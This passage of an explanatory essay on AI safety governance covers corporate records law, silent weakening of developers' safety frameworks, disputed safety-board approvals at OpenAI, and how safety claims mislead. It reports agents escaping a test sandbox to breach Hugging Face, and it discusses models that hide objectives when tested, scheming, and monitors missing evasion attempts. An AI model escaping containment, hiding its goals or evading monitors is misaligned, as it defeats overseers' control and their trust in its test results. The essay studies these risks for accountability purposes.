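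Most of the records that would show who approved a model probably fall outside the nine categories. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is not a board committee, and the chief executive's decision to release a model is not a board action. A shareholder could ask for the group's recommendation if the board had received it in connection with an action it took. If the directors had only listened to a briefing, the company could argue that the categories don't cover the slides.

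OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business. Section 220 covers the records of the company whose shares an investor owns and, in some circumstances, of its subsidiaries, but it does not mention parent organisations. An investor in OpenAI may therefore have no right under Section 220 to the committee's minutes.

Directors have a wider right to inspect records than shareholders do. They can examine "other corporate records" for any purpose reasonably related to their position, and a company that refuses has to prove that the purpose is improper. A director could use this right to demand the safety team's messages, but she would first have to suspect that nobody had really approved M.

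*Governor Meyer Signs SB21 Strengthening Delaware Corporate Law* (Delaware Office of the Governor, 2025) calls the new rules on access to company records a "balanced framework". *Recent Amendments to Delaware's "Books and Records" Statute* (Finkel and Blander, 2025) reports that supporters think the law merely codifies earlier court decisions, while critics include advocates for pension funds. *The Basics on Books and Records and SB 21* (Mondaq) describes a fear that judges will lose the freedom to fit the remedy to the case.

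The amendments matter more when the evidence is in electronic communications than when it is in minutes. A shareholder in Blue Bell's position could still get the minutes. The shareholders in *Goldstein v. Denner*, a dispute over the sale of a company, also obtained some electronic communications through a Section 220 demand, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Lessons from the Goldstein Opinion* (2022). Such communications are now harder to obtain. At an AI developer, staff may well argue over a model's readiness in chat messages, so the stricter test could determine whether shareholders see the evidence.

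### When the rules change after the approval

Even a complete record can be hard to judge if the company has since rewritten its rules. In *Silent Revision* (2026), Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute measured how often companies do this without notice. He collected the public versions of 12 developers' safety frameworks, along with whatever each developer had published about its changes. He compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions from seven of the companies, tracing each commitment from the older text to the newer one.

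He counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what followed from a test result. For each material change, he asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account would learn about it. He then classified the change as announced, partly announced (the account named the general area but not what had changed), or silent.

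Eight of the pairs came with some kind of account, but xAI had published none for its four. The eight pairs with accounts contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 were partly announced. Developers failed to identify 252 changes (64%) on a strict reading, which counts both groups, and 118 (30%) on a lenient reading, which counts only the silent ones.

About three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. On the strict reading, developers did not identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. On the lenient reading, the rates were nearly the same (33% and 30%). Developers were apparently about as likely to mention the general area of a weakened commitment as that of a strengthened one, but less likely to say that they had weakened it. Governance commitments, which cover matters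 such as who decides, had the highest rate of unidentified changes on the strict reading, at 78%.

The study has important limits. Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. Claude models did the first pass and the later checks, and Claude's developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies studied. Two further Claude models often disagreed with the final codes on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent. Their agreement was about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, below the 0.667 usually required for even tentative conclusions. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate moved from 53% but the strict rate barely changed. The strict result is therefore more robust, although it falls to 49% if one counts whole sections of a framework instead of individual commitments. Zhu also stresses that a silent change is not evidence of intent to hide it.

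Some of the individual changes would make an investigator's job harder. Google DeepMind once defined a threshold for AI research as progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version refers only to "historical rates". Suppose a committee had cleared a model because it sped up research by only 50%. An investigator who checked that decision against the new wording couldn't tell whether the committee had followed the rule. The same revision replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function", so an investigator working from the new text wouldn't know whose records to request.

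Zhu found that OpenAI's list of 12 changes for its April 2025 framework does not mention the exemption for smaller models trained to imitate a model below the High threshold. A reader who knew only the current text could mistake the exemption for a long-standing rule and use it to excuse a decision made before the exemption existed.

A version number doesn't always identify the text that applied. Meta replaced its version 1.1 with a different file under the same number, and the new file no longer covered models that merely matched the frontier. Anthropic has kept a list of changes to its Frontier Compliance Framework, but when Zhu collected his documents, the three earlier versions were missing from the site that hosts the framework. The list shows the company revised its risk tiers in March 2026 and some of its thresholds in June, so an outsider judging an approval from April couldn't read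 the tiers that applied to it.

A ninth entry in the record for M, a copy of the rules in force on the day, would largely solve this. Zhu proposes a public counterpart, in which developers would list each material change and its direction. A redline, a copy of the text with every edit marked, would also work. Anthropic published redlines for five revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but not for the largest, the move to version 3.

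### The case for thin records

One respectable reason for preferring short minutes is candour, since a junior researcher may be less willing to call M's trials worthless if her name will appear next to the remark. But the minutes only have to include her objection and the reason for it, not a transcript of the argument. This record can also protect her, because without it her colleagues could later claim that nobody had objected. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines make dissent easier by assigning someone to write it.

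Confidentiality is a better reason to keep a record secret than to keep it short. A full account of how the monitor missed four attempts would help anyone trying to evade the monitor, so the company has good reason not to publish the account, but it can still keep one. Even when a shareholder has a right to documents, the Delaware Code lets the company impose reasonable limits on how the shareholder uses and distributes them.

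Record-keeping also takes time, and a developer may make many small decisions in a week. But the eight entries for M would fit on one page, and the safety case would already contain most of the facts. If an emergency forces an oral decision, someone can write it down the same day.

Fear of litigation is the hardest objection to answer. Anything in the file may reach an opponent, and a written dissent would be especially useful to a plaintiff. The usual reply is that having no record is worse. Zeberkiewicz and Greco (2020), two Delaware lawyers, concluded from the Blue Bell ruling that boards need to document their deliberations adequately, and the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance published similar advice after *Goldstein*. If a board has no minutes, a court may also order it to produce whatever served in their place.

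That reply is a reason to keep minutes, but not necessarily informative ones. Under the 2025 amendments, a company that has formal minutes is largely protected from demands for its emails. A cautious lawyer might therefore recommend minutes that include a regular item on safety and note that the directors discussed it, but don't record who disagreed. Such minutes could help the directors defeat a Caremark claim while leaving an investigator unable to establish who approved M.

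## Approvals reported but disputed at OpenAI, 2022 to 2023

Before OpenAI set up its Safety Advisory Group, its Deployment Safety Board reviewed models ahead of release. Former insiders have described three occasions in 2022 and 2023 when Sam Altman reportedly gave colleagues a false impression of the safety board's work, twice in statements and once by omission. The reports help explain why OpenAI's directors stopped trusting him. The directors dismissed him in November 2023, saying that he "was not consistently candid" with them, and he returned within days.

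Some accounts describe the safety board as a joint committee with Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor at the time, while others treat it as OpenAI's own. Neither company is known to have published the board's rules or minutes, so outsiders can't look up whether it approved whole models or individual features, or whether a small public trial needed its approval.

*The Optimist* (2025), by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, covers all three episodes and draws on insiders' accounts. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz examined Altman's trustworthiness again in The New Yorker in April 2026. They described internal memos that amounted to "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). Witnesses then testified under oath in *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in a federal court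 in Oakland, California, the same month. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accused the company, its president Greg Brockman, Altman and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission.

### Three features of GPT-4

Hagey writes that in the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's board that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the then-unreleased GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University, asked for the documentation and found that the committee had approved only one.

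Farrow's version differs slightly. In a thread about the New Yorker investigation, quoted in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, he wrote that Toner discovered "the most controversial features" lacked approval. Both versions can be true if the committee had approved the least controversial of the three enhancements. But Farrow's accusation is more serious because it means Altman's assurance was wrong about the features that most needed review.

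Neither version explains what happened to the reportedly unapproved features. The committee might have rejected them, postponed them, never received them, or approved them without a written record. Nobody has published the documents Toner received, so it is unclear whether they recorded that approval was missing or just contained no record of approval. A director who finds no approval on file has good reason to stop relying on the assurance, but she still has to ask the committee's members what they decided.

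There are no reports that Altman faced any immediate penalty. The lasting consequence was a loss of trust. In May 2024 Toner said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said the four directors who dismissed him had come to feel they couldn't believe what he told them. Fortune (2024) reported the interview, and OpenAI did not respond to its request for comment. At the trial two years later, Toner again described a pattern of poor candour, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*.

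If Hagey and Farrow are right, Altman told the directors something false. Whether he lied depends on what he believed at the time, which no published evidence settles. A colleague might have told him that all three features had been approved. He might have assumed that a favourable discussion amounted to approval, or that a decision about GPT-4 covered everything built on it. No direct evidence supports any of these explanations, but no published message shows that Altman knew two approvals were missing.

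An honest mistake would not fully excuse Altman. The directors had no part in the safety committee's work and depended on him to report it accurately. If he hadn't checked, he could have told them that he believed the features had approval and that he would confirm it. Toner's request for documents was evidently enough to expose the error, so Altman could presumably have found it by making the same request before the meeting.

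### The GPT-4 test in India

Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, according to Hagey. The directors learned of it by accident, when an OpenAI employee stopped one of them in the hallway after a six-hour board meeting and mentioned the test. Neither Altman nor Brockman, who was also a director, had brought it up during the meeting.

The complaint in this case is that Altman said nothing to people who would have expected to be told. No one has reported that he made a false statement, but a director who had just spent six hours discussing the company could reasonably have assumed that its main safety process was working.

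This missing approval is better established than those in the other episodes because Microsoft eventually confirmed it. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Kevin Roose of The New York Times that he had heard Microsoft was testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India without the safety board's approval. A Microsoft spokesman first denied that the tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, but the company later acknowledged that some had included results from an early version of GPT-4. It said the safety board had not reviewed those tests beforehand but had approved them afterwards.

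Microsoft had no obvious reason to admit this if it wasn't true. Its first answer shows that a company's account can be unreliable even when nobody is known to have lied. The spokesman may have asked the wrong team. If Roose had accepted the denial, the public record would now contain a confident statement that the test never involved GPT-4.

It is less clear whether the test broke a rule, because someone at Microsoft might not have counted a small trial as a deployment. But members of the public were using the system, and the safety board presumably existed to review such use. The board approved the tests after the first users had already seen the results.

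Different people may also be responsible for the test and for not telling the board about it. Microsoft ran the trial, and who at OpenAI agreed to it, if anyone, is not publicly known. Altman's responsibility for not telling the directors depends on when he found out. Hagey's account implies that people inside OpenAI knew about the test by the time of the meeting, since an ordinary employee could raise it in a hallway. It does not establish that Altman knew and decided to keep quiet. He may have known and thought the test too minor for the board, which would have been a poor judgement about what directors needed to know.

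TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* calls the deployment in India one of the red flags that led the directors to dismiss Altman. It also describes how OpenAI's lawyers defended the company's record at the trial by having a witness named Campbell agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company. The comparison may have damaged Musk's standing as a critic, but it had no bearing on who had approved the test in India.

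### The exemption for a new model

The best sworn evidence concerns a conversation between Altman and Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024. The jury watched a video of her deposition on 6 May 2026, as Peters (2026) reported in The Verge. Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had determined that a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No."

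Murati was well placed to act on what Altman told her. She managed the engineering, research, product and safety teams, according to Eastern Eye's *Mira Murati claims Sam Altman fostered rivalry among OpenAI executives*. If she had accepted his statement, the model could have been released without review, and the file might have contained only her recollection of what he said about the lawyers.

Instead, Murati asked Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, whose department had supposedly given the opinion. She testified that there was a "misalignment" between what Kwon and Altman were saying, and that she sent the model through the safety board anyway.

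The New Yorker and Hagey both identify the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and more recent version of GPT-4. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, which covers her trial testimony, relies on The New Yorker for the identification. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November 2023, eleven days before the directors dismissed Altman, so the dispute was probably still recent when they were deciding what to do.

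Accounts of Kwon's reply vary in strength. According to an earlier TechCrunch summary of Hagey's book, the company's top lawyer denied saying that the model needed no review. A "misalignment" could mean a flat denial, or that Kwon had said something more qualified than Altman reported. Futurism's *Under Threat of Perjury* goes further than the reported testimony, describing Altman as claiming that lawyers had "greenlit" the company to skip safety protocols. In Murati's account, Altman claimed only that the lawyers thought the model fell outside the review requirement.

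The dispute may have come from an honest misunderstanding. GPT-4 Turbo was an update to an existing model, and a lawyer might have remarked in passing that such updates didn't usually need review, which Altman could have taken as a ruling. Another lawyer in the department might have given him a view that Kwon didn't share. Altman may also have wanted to launch quickly and invented a legal opinion to end the argument.

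Murati's evidence favours the last explanation but doesn't prove it. She testified under oath, and the statement she described was specific and easy to check. But the lawyer asked about her understanding, and she doesn't appear to have been present when Altman spoke to the legal department, if he ever did. The missing evidence is a full account from Kwon of his conversations with Altman about the model, and any messages Altman had received from other lawyers.

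Other parts of Murati's testimony suggest a fourth possibility. She complained that Altman said one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Eastern Eye reports that she believed he said what he thought people wanted to hear. A manager with this habit might tell Murati that the lawyers were content and tell the lawyers that Murati would handle the review, without planning to get a model past the safety board. The habit would still be dangerous in a chief executive whose colleagues relied on him to pass on approvals.

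### Murati's own messages

Several apparently separate sources for the exemption episode lead back to Murati. Hagey describes Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Murati collecting evidence about Altman's conduct, including screenshots from Murati's Slack messages. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever testified that he had compiled a 52-page memo for the independent directors and that Murati had supplied most of its screenshots. He had believed what she told him and had not checked some of it with the other people involved. Accounts of the episode in the book, the memo and the testimony therefore shouldn't count as three independent confirmations.

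The screenshots may still be valuable because the messages predate the lawsuit and Murati's own company, which competes with OpenAI. A message in which Kwon contradicted Altman would be strong evidence of what Kwon thought that day, but weaker evidence of what Altman had heard earlier.

Accounts of Murati's part in the dismissal differ. In March 2024, New York Times reporter Isaac (2024) wrote that she had approached the board with concerns about Altman in the weeks before it fired him. Murati replied in a note to staff that she had never reached out to the board to give feedback about him. She wrote that she had answered individual directors when they contacted her and had told them nothing Altman didn't already know. She also called the old board's actions perplexing. According to a summary of The Verge's article *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*,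 Toner testified at the trial that Murati and Sutskever had provided the documentation behind the board's decision.

According to the same summary, messages that came out in court show Murati in contact with Altman about his possible return while she privately supported the board's decision. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman, while out of the job, texted her to ask which way events were heading, and she told him it looked "very bad". Field (2026), in the original Verge article, concluded that Murati had documentary evidence but that it mostly confused her own account.

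Murati says she backed Altman's return because she feared the company would fall apart. That is plausible, since more than 750 employees had threatened to resign. She could have believed both that Altman misled her about a safety review and that firing him would wreck the company. But she is a less convincing witness against him because she told different people different things during the crisis, which is what she accuses him of doing.

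These doubts concern Murati's role in the dismissal far more than her conversation with Kwon. Nothing in her reported messages suggests that Kwon agreed with Altman or that the legal department had exempted the model. The doubts are a reason to seek Kwon's evidence, but only a weak reason to disbelieve Murati's. She called her criticism of Altman "completely management related" and said she had wanted him to lead clearly and not undermine her. She did not present the matter as a safety scandal.

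### What Altman and OpenAI have replied

Soon after Toner's podcast interview, Altman said at a United Nations AI summit in Geneva in May 2024 that he respectfully but very significantly disagreed with her recollection of events. He did not address the three approvals individually.

Altman's testimony in May 2026 added little about the disputed approvals. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used statements by Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. Asked whether he was an honest person, Altman said "I believe so", then changed his answer to yes when the lawyer questioned the phrase, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. He acknowledged that he had heard people call him deceptive. When the lawyer asked him about statements by Murati and other former colleagues, he repeatedly said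 that he hadn't seen their testimony, which neither confirmed nor denied that he had misdescribed the legal department's view. He also challenged Musk's motives, testifying that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it.

OpenAI's main defence is an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which finished in March 2024. According to the summary OpenAI published, the lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". They found that the dismissal followed a breakdown in the relationship and a loss of trust, and did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. They also criticised the directors for acting without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond.

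Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, and Larry Summers, then a fellow director, relied on these findings in The Economist in May 2024 to answer an article there by Toner and Tasha McCauley, another director who had dismissed Altman. Toner and McCauley had argued that OpenAI's experience showed AI companies could not govern themselves, and reported that senior leaders had privately accused Altman of creating a "toxic culture of lying". Taylor and Summers rejected their claims, pointing out that WilmerHale had found no safety concern that required Altman's removal. They wrote that in six months of almost daily contact with the company they had found him "highly forthcoming".

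The review deserves weight because WilmerHale saw far more documents than any journalist and had no part in the original dispute. It is evidence against the claims that GPT-4 was too dangerous to release or that the directors fired Altman to stop a dangerous product. But it doesn't contradict the reports about approvals, because directors can lose trust in a chief executive over what he told them about safety reviews without thinking any particular model unsafe. OpenAI has not released the full findings, and the published summary doesn't mention the three features, the test in India or the exemption, so readers can't tell whether WilmerHale investigated them and found an innocent explanation.

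Taylor and Summers also had a stake in the review because they had overseen it. Their favourable experience of Altman began after he returned, when he knew that another complaint about candour could get him fired. That experience is reasonable evidence of how he treated the new board, but much weaker evidence of what he said to the old one in December 2022.

Like Toner, McCauley testified at the trial as a former director who had concluded that Altman should be removed, so her testimony helps to explain the decision but is not an independent check on it. The safety board's members would be better witnesses to what they had approved, and the safety board's records would be better evidence still.

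### What the court decided

On 18 May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's claims after less than two hours of deliberation. Its role was only advisory, but the judge accepted the verdict at once. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that the jurors found he had sued too late. Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* explains that, because of this finding, the jury never reached the question of whether Altman and Brockman had breached their duty to OpenAI's mission. Engadget's description of the two men as "not liable" could therefore wrongly suggest that the jury had weighed the accusations against them.

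Musk said he would appeal, and complained that the court had ruled on "a calendar technicality". Even on the merits, the jurors could have decided every claim without deciding whether the legal department had ever exempted GPT-4 Turbo from review. His claims were for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which concern what OpenAI's leaders did with a charity's assets. Murati's evidence about the safety board mattered mainly to whether the jurors should believe Altman on other subjects.

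## What makes a safety claim misleading, and how such claims arise

People who accuse a company of misleading them about safety may mean that it said something false, that it had no good evidence, or that it was dishonest. The dispute over what Altman told OpenAI's directors involves all three accusations, and each needs its own answer. It therefore helps to ask four questions about any safety claim:

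- Is it true?
- Does the evidence support it?
- Did the speaker believe it?
- What would the recipient infer from it?

Whether a safety claim is misleading depends on what the recipient infers from it. Knowing whether the claim was true, whether evidence supported it and whether the speaker believed it helps to show what went wrong and how far the speaker is to blame.

The answers often differ. If M, the invented model from the earlier sections, is safe but nobody has tested it, the claim "M is safe" is true but unsupported. A well-supported claim can also be false, because a poor monitor can pass 300 trials by luck. And people often sincerely believe things they have never checked.

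### Lies, errors and omissions

The table applies the questions to five statements that the executive might hear about M's monitor.

| | What happens | True? | Supported? | Believed? | What the executive wrongly infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | An engineer says the monitor runs in every session, knowing that he switched it off for ten programmers | No | No | No | The monitor covers everyone |
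| Negligent claim | He says the same thing without looking at the settings | Perhaps | No | Yes | Someone has checked |
| Honest error | He checks the settings, but a faulty display shows the monitor running when it is off | No | It seemed to | Yes | The monitor covers everyone |
| Misleading omission | The safety team reports 300 catches out of 300 and leaves out an earlier batch with four misses | Yes | Yes | Yes | The monitor has never missed |
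| Stale claim | The team repeats its March result in June, after engineers have updated M | It was in March | It was in March | Usually | The result applies to the current M |

The negligent engineer's claim that the monitor runs in every session is misleading even if it happens to be true. One could argue that nobody misled the executive, since his belief about the monitor is correct, but he also wrongly believes that somebody checked, and he may let in another 200 programmers as a result. To make that decision, he needs to know how sure the company is about the risk.

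Leaving out the four misses to get M approved can be as dishonest as lying. The omission can also be innocent if the team fixed the fault and decided that the earlier batch no longer mattered. The executive might think it still matters, because a monitor that testers adjust until it passes may catch only the tricks they used.

A safety claim that was true when made can become misleading as the developer's models change. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the model card for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a model stays below the alert threshold for a dangerous capability, Google assumes that any model it develops before the next regular round of tests is below the threshold too. The reviewers object that the developer is meanwhile working to improve some of the abilities whose absence makes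 the model safe. For example, a model that understands its own situation is more useful as an assistant but also better able to deceive. The reviewers want developers to state in advance what behaviour would make a safety case invalid.

In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits to deciding every six months whether to update the safety report on each of its most capable models, and sooner if it has reason to think the original justification no longer holds. It can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. The old model may still have millions of users then, and they would be relying on the old report.

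### What 300 clean runs support

Suppose the testers also give M 300 ordinary programming tasks, and it takes no unsafe action in any of them. Someone writes, truthfully, that "M showed no unsafe behaviour in testing". The executive infers that unsafe actions will be very rare.

The arithmetic gives him less comfort. If M has a probability *p* of doing something unsafe in each run, the probability of 300 clean runs is (1 − *p*) to the power of 300. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%:

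1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If the true failure rate were above about 1%, the tests would probably have produced at least one failure. Any rate below 1% is reasonably compatible with the results. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three: if *n* trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

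If the company then runs M 100,000 times a day, a rate of 1% means about 1,000 unsafe actions a day. The 1% is an upper bound, not an estimate, so the executive can't tell from these tests whether to expect 1,000 a day, far fewer, or none. To bring the bound down to one unsafe action a day, the testers would need about 300,000 test runs with no unsafe actions.

Even the 1% upper bound holds only if the runs are independent and represent the work M will do. Suppose the testers wrote ten tasks and made 30 small variations of each. If M treats all the variations of a task alike, they have in effect run only ten trials, and the upper bound is 26%. If M will later work on tasks quite unlike the ones in the tests, the bound does not apply to those tasks.

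A fairer sentence would be only a little longer: "We saw no unsafe action in 300 runs on typical tasks, which is consistent with a rate of up to about 1%." The executive could then ask how bad an unsafe action might be and how often the company intends to run M.

### What a summary does to five premises

Uncertainty can also disappear when someone condenses a long argument. Suppose the case for M needs five premises:

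1. The monitor runs in every session.
2. The staged attempts resemble the ones M would make.
3. The programmers have the same version of M as the testers.
4. Nobody can alter the logs.
5. Someone will respond to an alert in time.

The safety team thinks that each of the five premises is 95% likely to be true, and that they are independent. The probability that all five hold is therefore 0.95 to the power of 5, or about 77%, which leaves nearly a one in four chance that at least one is wrong. The one-page summary may say only that M is "safe for internal use".

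The 77% is the probability that all five premises hold. M could still be safe if one of them failed, since it might behave well even with the monitor switched off. The 77% assumes that the premises are independent. If they tend to hold or fail together, the figure could be as high as 95%, but it can't be below 75% however they are related. To be 95% confident that all five independent premises hold, the team would need about 99% confidence in each.

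Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases, similarly carry probabilities through the steps of an argument to calculate a numerical measure of confidence in the main claim. They calculate it only for arguments that are already logically sound.

Few real safety cases have such tidy numbers. When Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0 to review Google DeepMind's case, they decided against publishing point estimates because the probabilities were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. An invented percentage could itself mislead. They recommend that reviewers ask the developer which parts of its case it considers weakest. The developer could include the answer in its summary by writing, for example, "Safe for internal use, but we are least sure that someone would respond to an alert in time," so that the executive would know what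 to ask about.

### Was OpenAI's sandbox claim misleading?

OpenAI's governance framework, published on 28 May 2026, includes a test case for the definition: "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." Egress is outgoing network traffic. In July, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an evaluation of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face.

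OpenAI has a reasonable defence of this sentence. The sentence appears in a list of security measures, in a row about insider threats, next to statements about screening and training employees. OpenAI describes the list as non-exhaustive and doesn't claim that any one measure is sufficient. "Restricted" doesn't mean closed, and "by default" allows for exceptions. The framework also mainly covers models OpenAI has released, whereas an internal research model did most of the damage in July.

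The test environment seems to have fitted the description too. OpenAI (2026) wrote after the incident that its benchmarks ran in "a highly isolated environment", and later added that this one had given the models no direct internet access. The models got out through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, and the later discovery of such a flaw doesn't make an earlier description of the environment misleading.

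The framework is written partly for regulators, and the risks it covers include loss of control over a model. On the critical reading, a regulator could reasonably conclude from the sentence that OpenAI's models can't reach the internet unless an employee lets them.

Some people at OpenAI had reason to know better. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises the company's technical report, describes a monitoring tool's alert on 27 June, after which on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen agents accessing the internet without permission. This was within days of the framework's publication, but the dates are too rough to show which came first.

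The sentence was probably true, because the sandbox and the restrictions existed. The evidence that they could contain a model was weaker than it looked, because agents had already got round the restrictions. There is no sign that whoever drafted the sentence disbelieved it or had heard what the team saw. Whether it misled a reader depends on what the reader wanted to know. An auditor asking how OpenAI stops employees from stealing a model would have learned something true, but an official asking whether a model could get out would have been left with a false impression.

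The definition therefore works only if one specifies who the reasonable recipient is and what they are trying to decide. For an official concerned with containment, the sentence was misleading, probably because the company honestly failed to connect what two of its parts knew. That explanation is harder to believe after 27 June, when an alert had added to what the internal team already knew. A few extra words saying that agents had sometimes evaded the restrictions would have corrected the impression.

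### Caveats lost on the way up

The launch of the space shuttle Challenger is a well-known example of a warning that never reached the people who needed it. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning. Forecasters expected freezing weather, and the engineers feared the cold would stiffen the rubber seals in the boosters. They didn't want to launch below 53°F, the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight.

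NASA managers on the call challenged the engineers' data. Thiokol's managers then conferred in private, overruled the engineers and faxed NASA a signed recommendation to launch. The NASA managers who received it didn't tell the senior officials who made the final decision about the engineers' objections. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. A presidential commission later found that the senior officials hadn't known of Thiokol's original advice against launching, or that some of its engineers still opposed the launch.

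Thiokol did recommend launching, but an official who heard only that would wrongly infer that its engineers were content. The managers in between could create this impression without lying. They regarded the question of the seals as settled at their own level, and people who think a question is settled tend to pass on the answer without the argument.

The committee's condition and dissent over M could be lost in the same way if the summary written for the executive says only that monitoring is adequate. The writer may have left them out to save him time.

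### One-sided arguments

Information can also be missing before anyone writes a summary, if the people who build a safety case never look for reasons to doubt it. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, is the best-known critic of safety cases for this reason. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), she points out that regulators differ greatly in how they decide whether a system is safe enough and in what evidence they require. In a safety-case regime, the developer has considerable freedom to choose its own argument.

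*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises her main complaint as confirmation bias. Authors who presume that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and tend to ignore evidence that it isn't. She also objects to attempts to provide assurance after the fact. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes the result as a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and spend little time making it safe.

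Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, accept that the risk of confirmation bias is a credible objection. But they argue that some of the other criticism rests on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only ever produce a safety case at the end of development. That reply is less useful to AI developers, because the later York paper by Feakins, Habli and colleagues found that AI safety cases are mostly produced at the end.

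Another reply is that a good safety case must also examine why the system might be unsafe. This is good practice, but people may not be able to follow it. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

A contributor to a 2014 mailing-list discussion, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, objected to Leveson's use of the term "confirmation bias" and conceded only that safety cases might lead to more false conclusions than a regime of fixed precautions. The contributor also correctly pointed out that a system can be acceptably safe even if the argument for its safety is badly flawed. Whether a safety claim is true is therefore a separate question from whether the argument supports it. But an executive who has only a badly flawed argument to go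 on has no good way of knowing whether the system is safe.

The practical answer may be to have someone argue that the system is unsafe. Barrett and colleagues examined DeepMind's safety case by trying to show that the system was not safe to deploy, a technique they credit to Leveson. OpenAI's proposed dissent reports would do something similar inside the company. Both approaches still leave room for bias, but a critic's biases are likely to differ from the author's.

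### Evidence of the wrong kind

Even a fair-minded author with plenty of time may rely on tests that can't support a safety claim. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that this is now common. Developers mostly test how models behave, while laws and policies increasingly call for evidence about what models are like inside, such as evidence that they have no hidden objectives.

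Their central argument is that if M had a hidden objective and concealed it whenever it recognised a test, its test results would look the same as those of a model with no hidden objective. More runs of the same kind wouldn't help, because the bound from 300 clean runs, or 300,000, applies only if M behaves the same way in tests as in deployment.

A safety claim is called "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check behind it under comparable conditions, or if the evidence isn't enough to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true, but readers are mistaken if they treat it as better established than it is.

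Seth and Sankarapu sort safety claims by the evidence each needs. They consider behavioural tests sufficient to show that a model has a capability or to bound its bias. They think evaluators also need evidence from inside the model to show that it isn't deceptive or has no hidden objective. One source is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a model's internal activity. They cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

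Such results are promising, but a 1% error rate would still produce about 1,000 false alarms a day over 100,000 honest responses. Outside evaluators also rarely have the access needed to run probes, and according to the paper, methods for examining a model's internal workings aren't mature enough to close the gap alone.

This is a position paper, and its verdicts on which evidence is "sufficient" are the authors' judgements. Behavioural tests are more useful than its central argument might suggest. To pass them all, a model with a hidden objective has to recognise every test and never make a mistake, which gets harder as the tests become more varied and realistic. Good results should therefore raise an executive's confidence that M has no hidden objective, but they don't justify telling him that the company has verified it.

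### A claim that outgrew its scope

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that addressed scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The company argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm this way only if it was as stealthy as the most skilled humans and had at least a basic awareness of its own situation. It tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on tasks that stood in for these abilities and concluded that the model wasn't capable enough.

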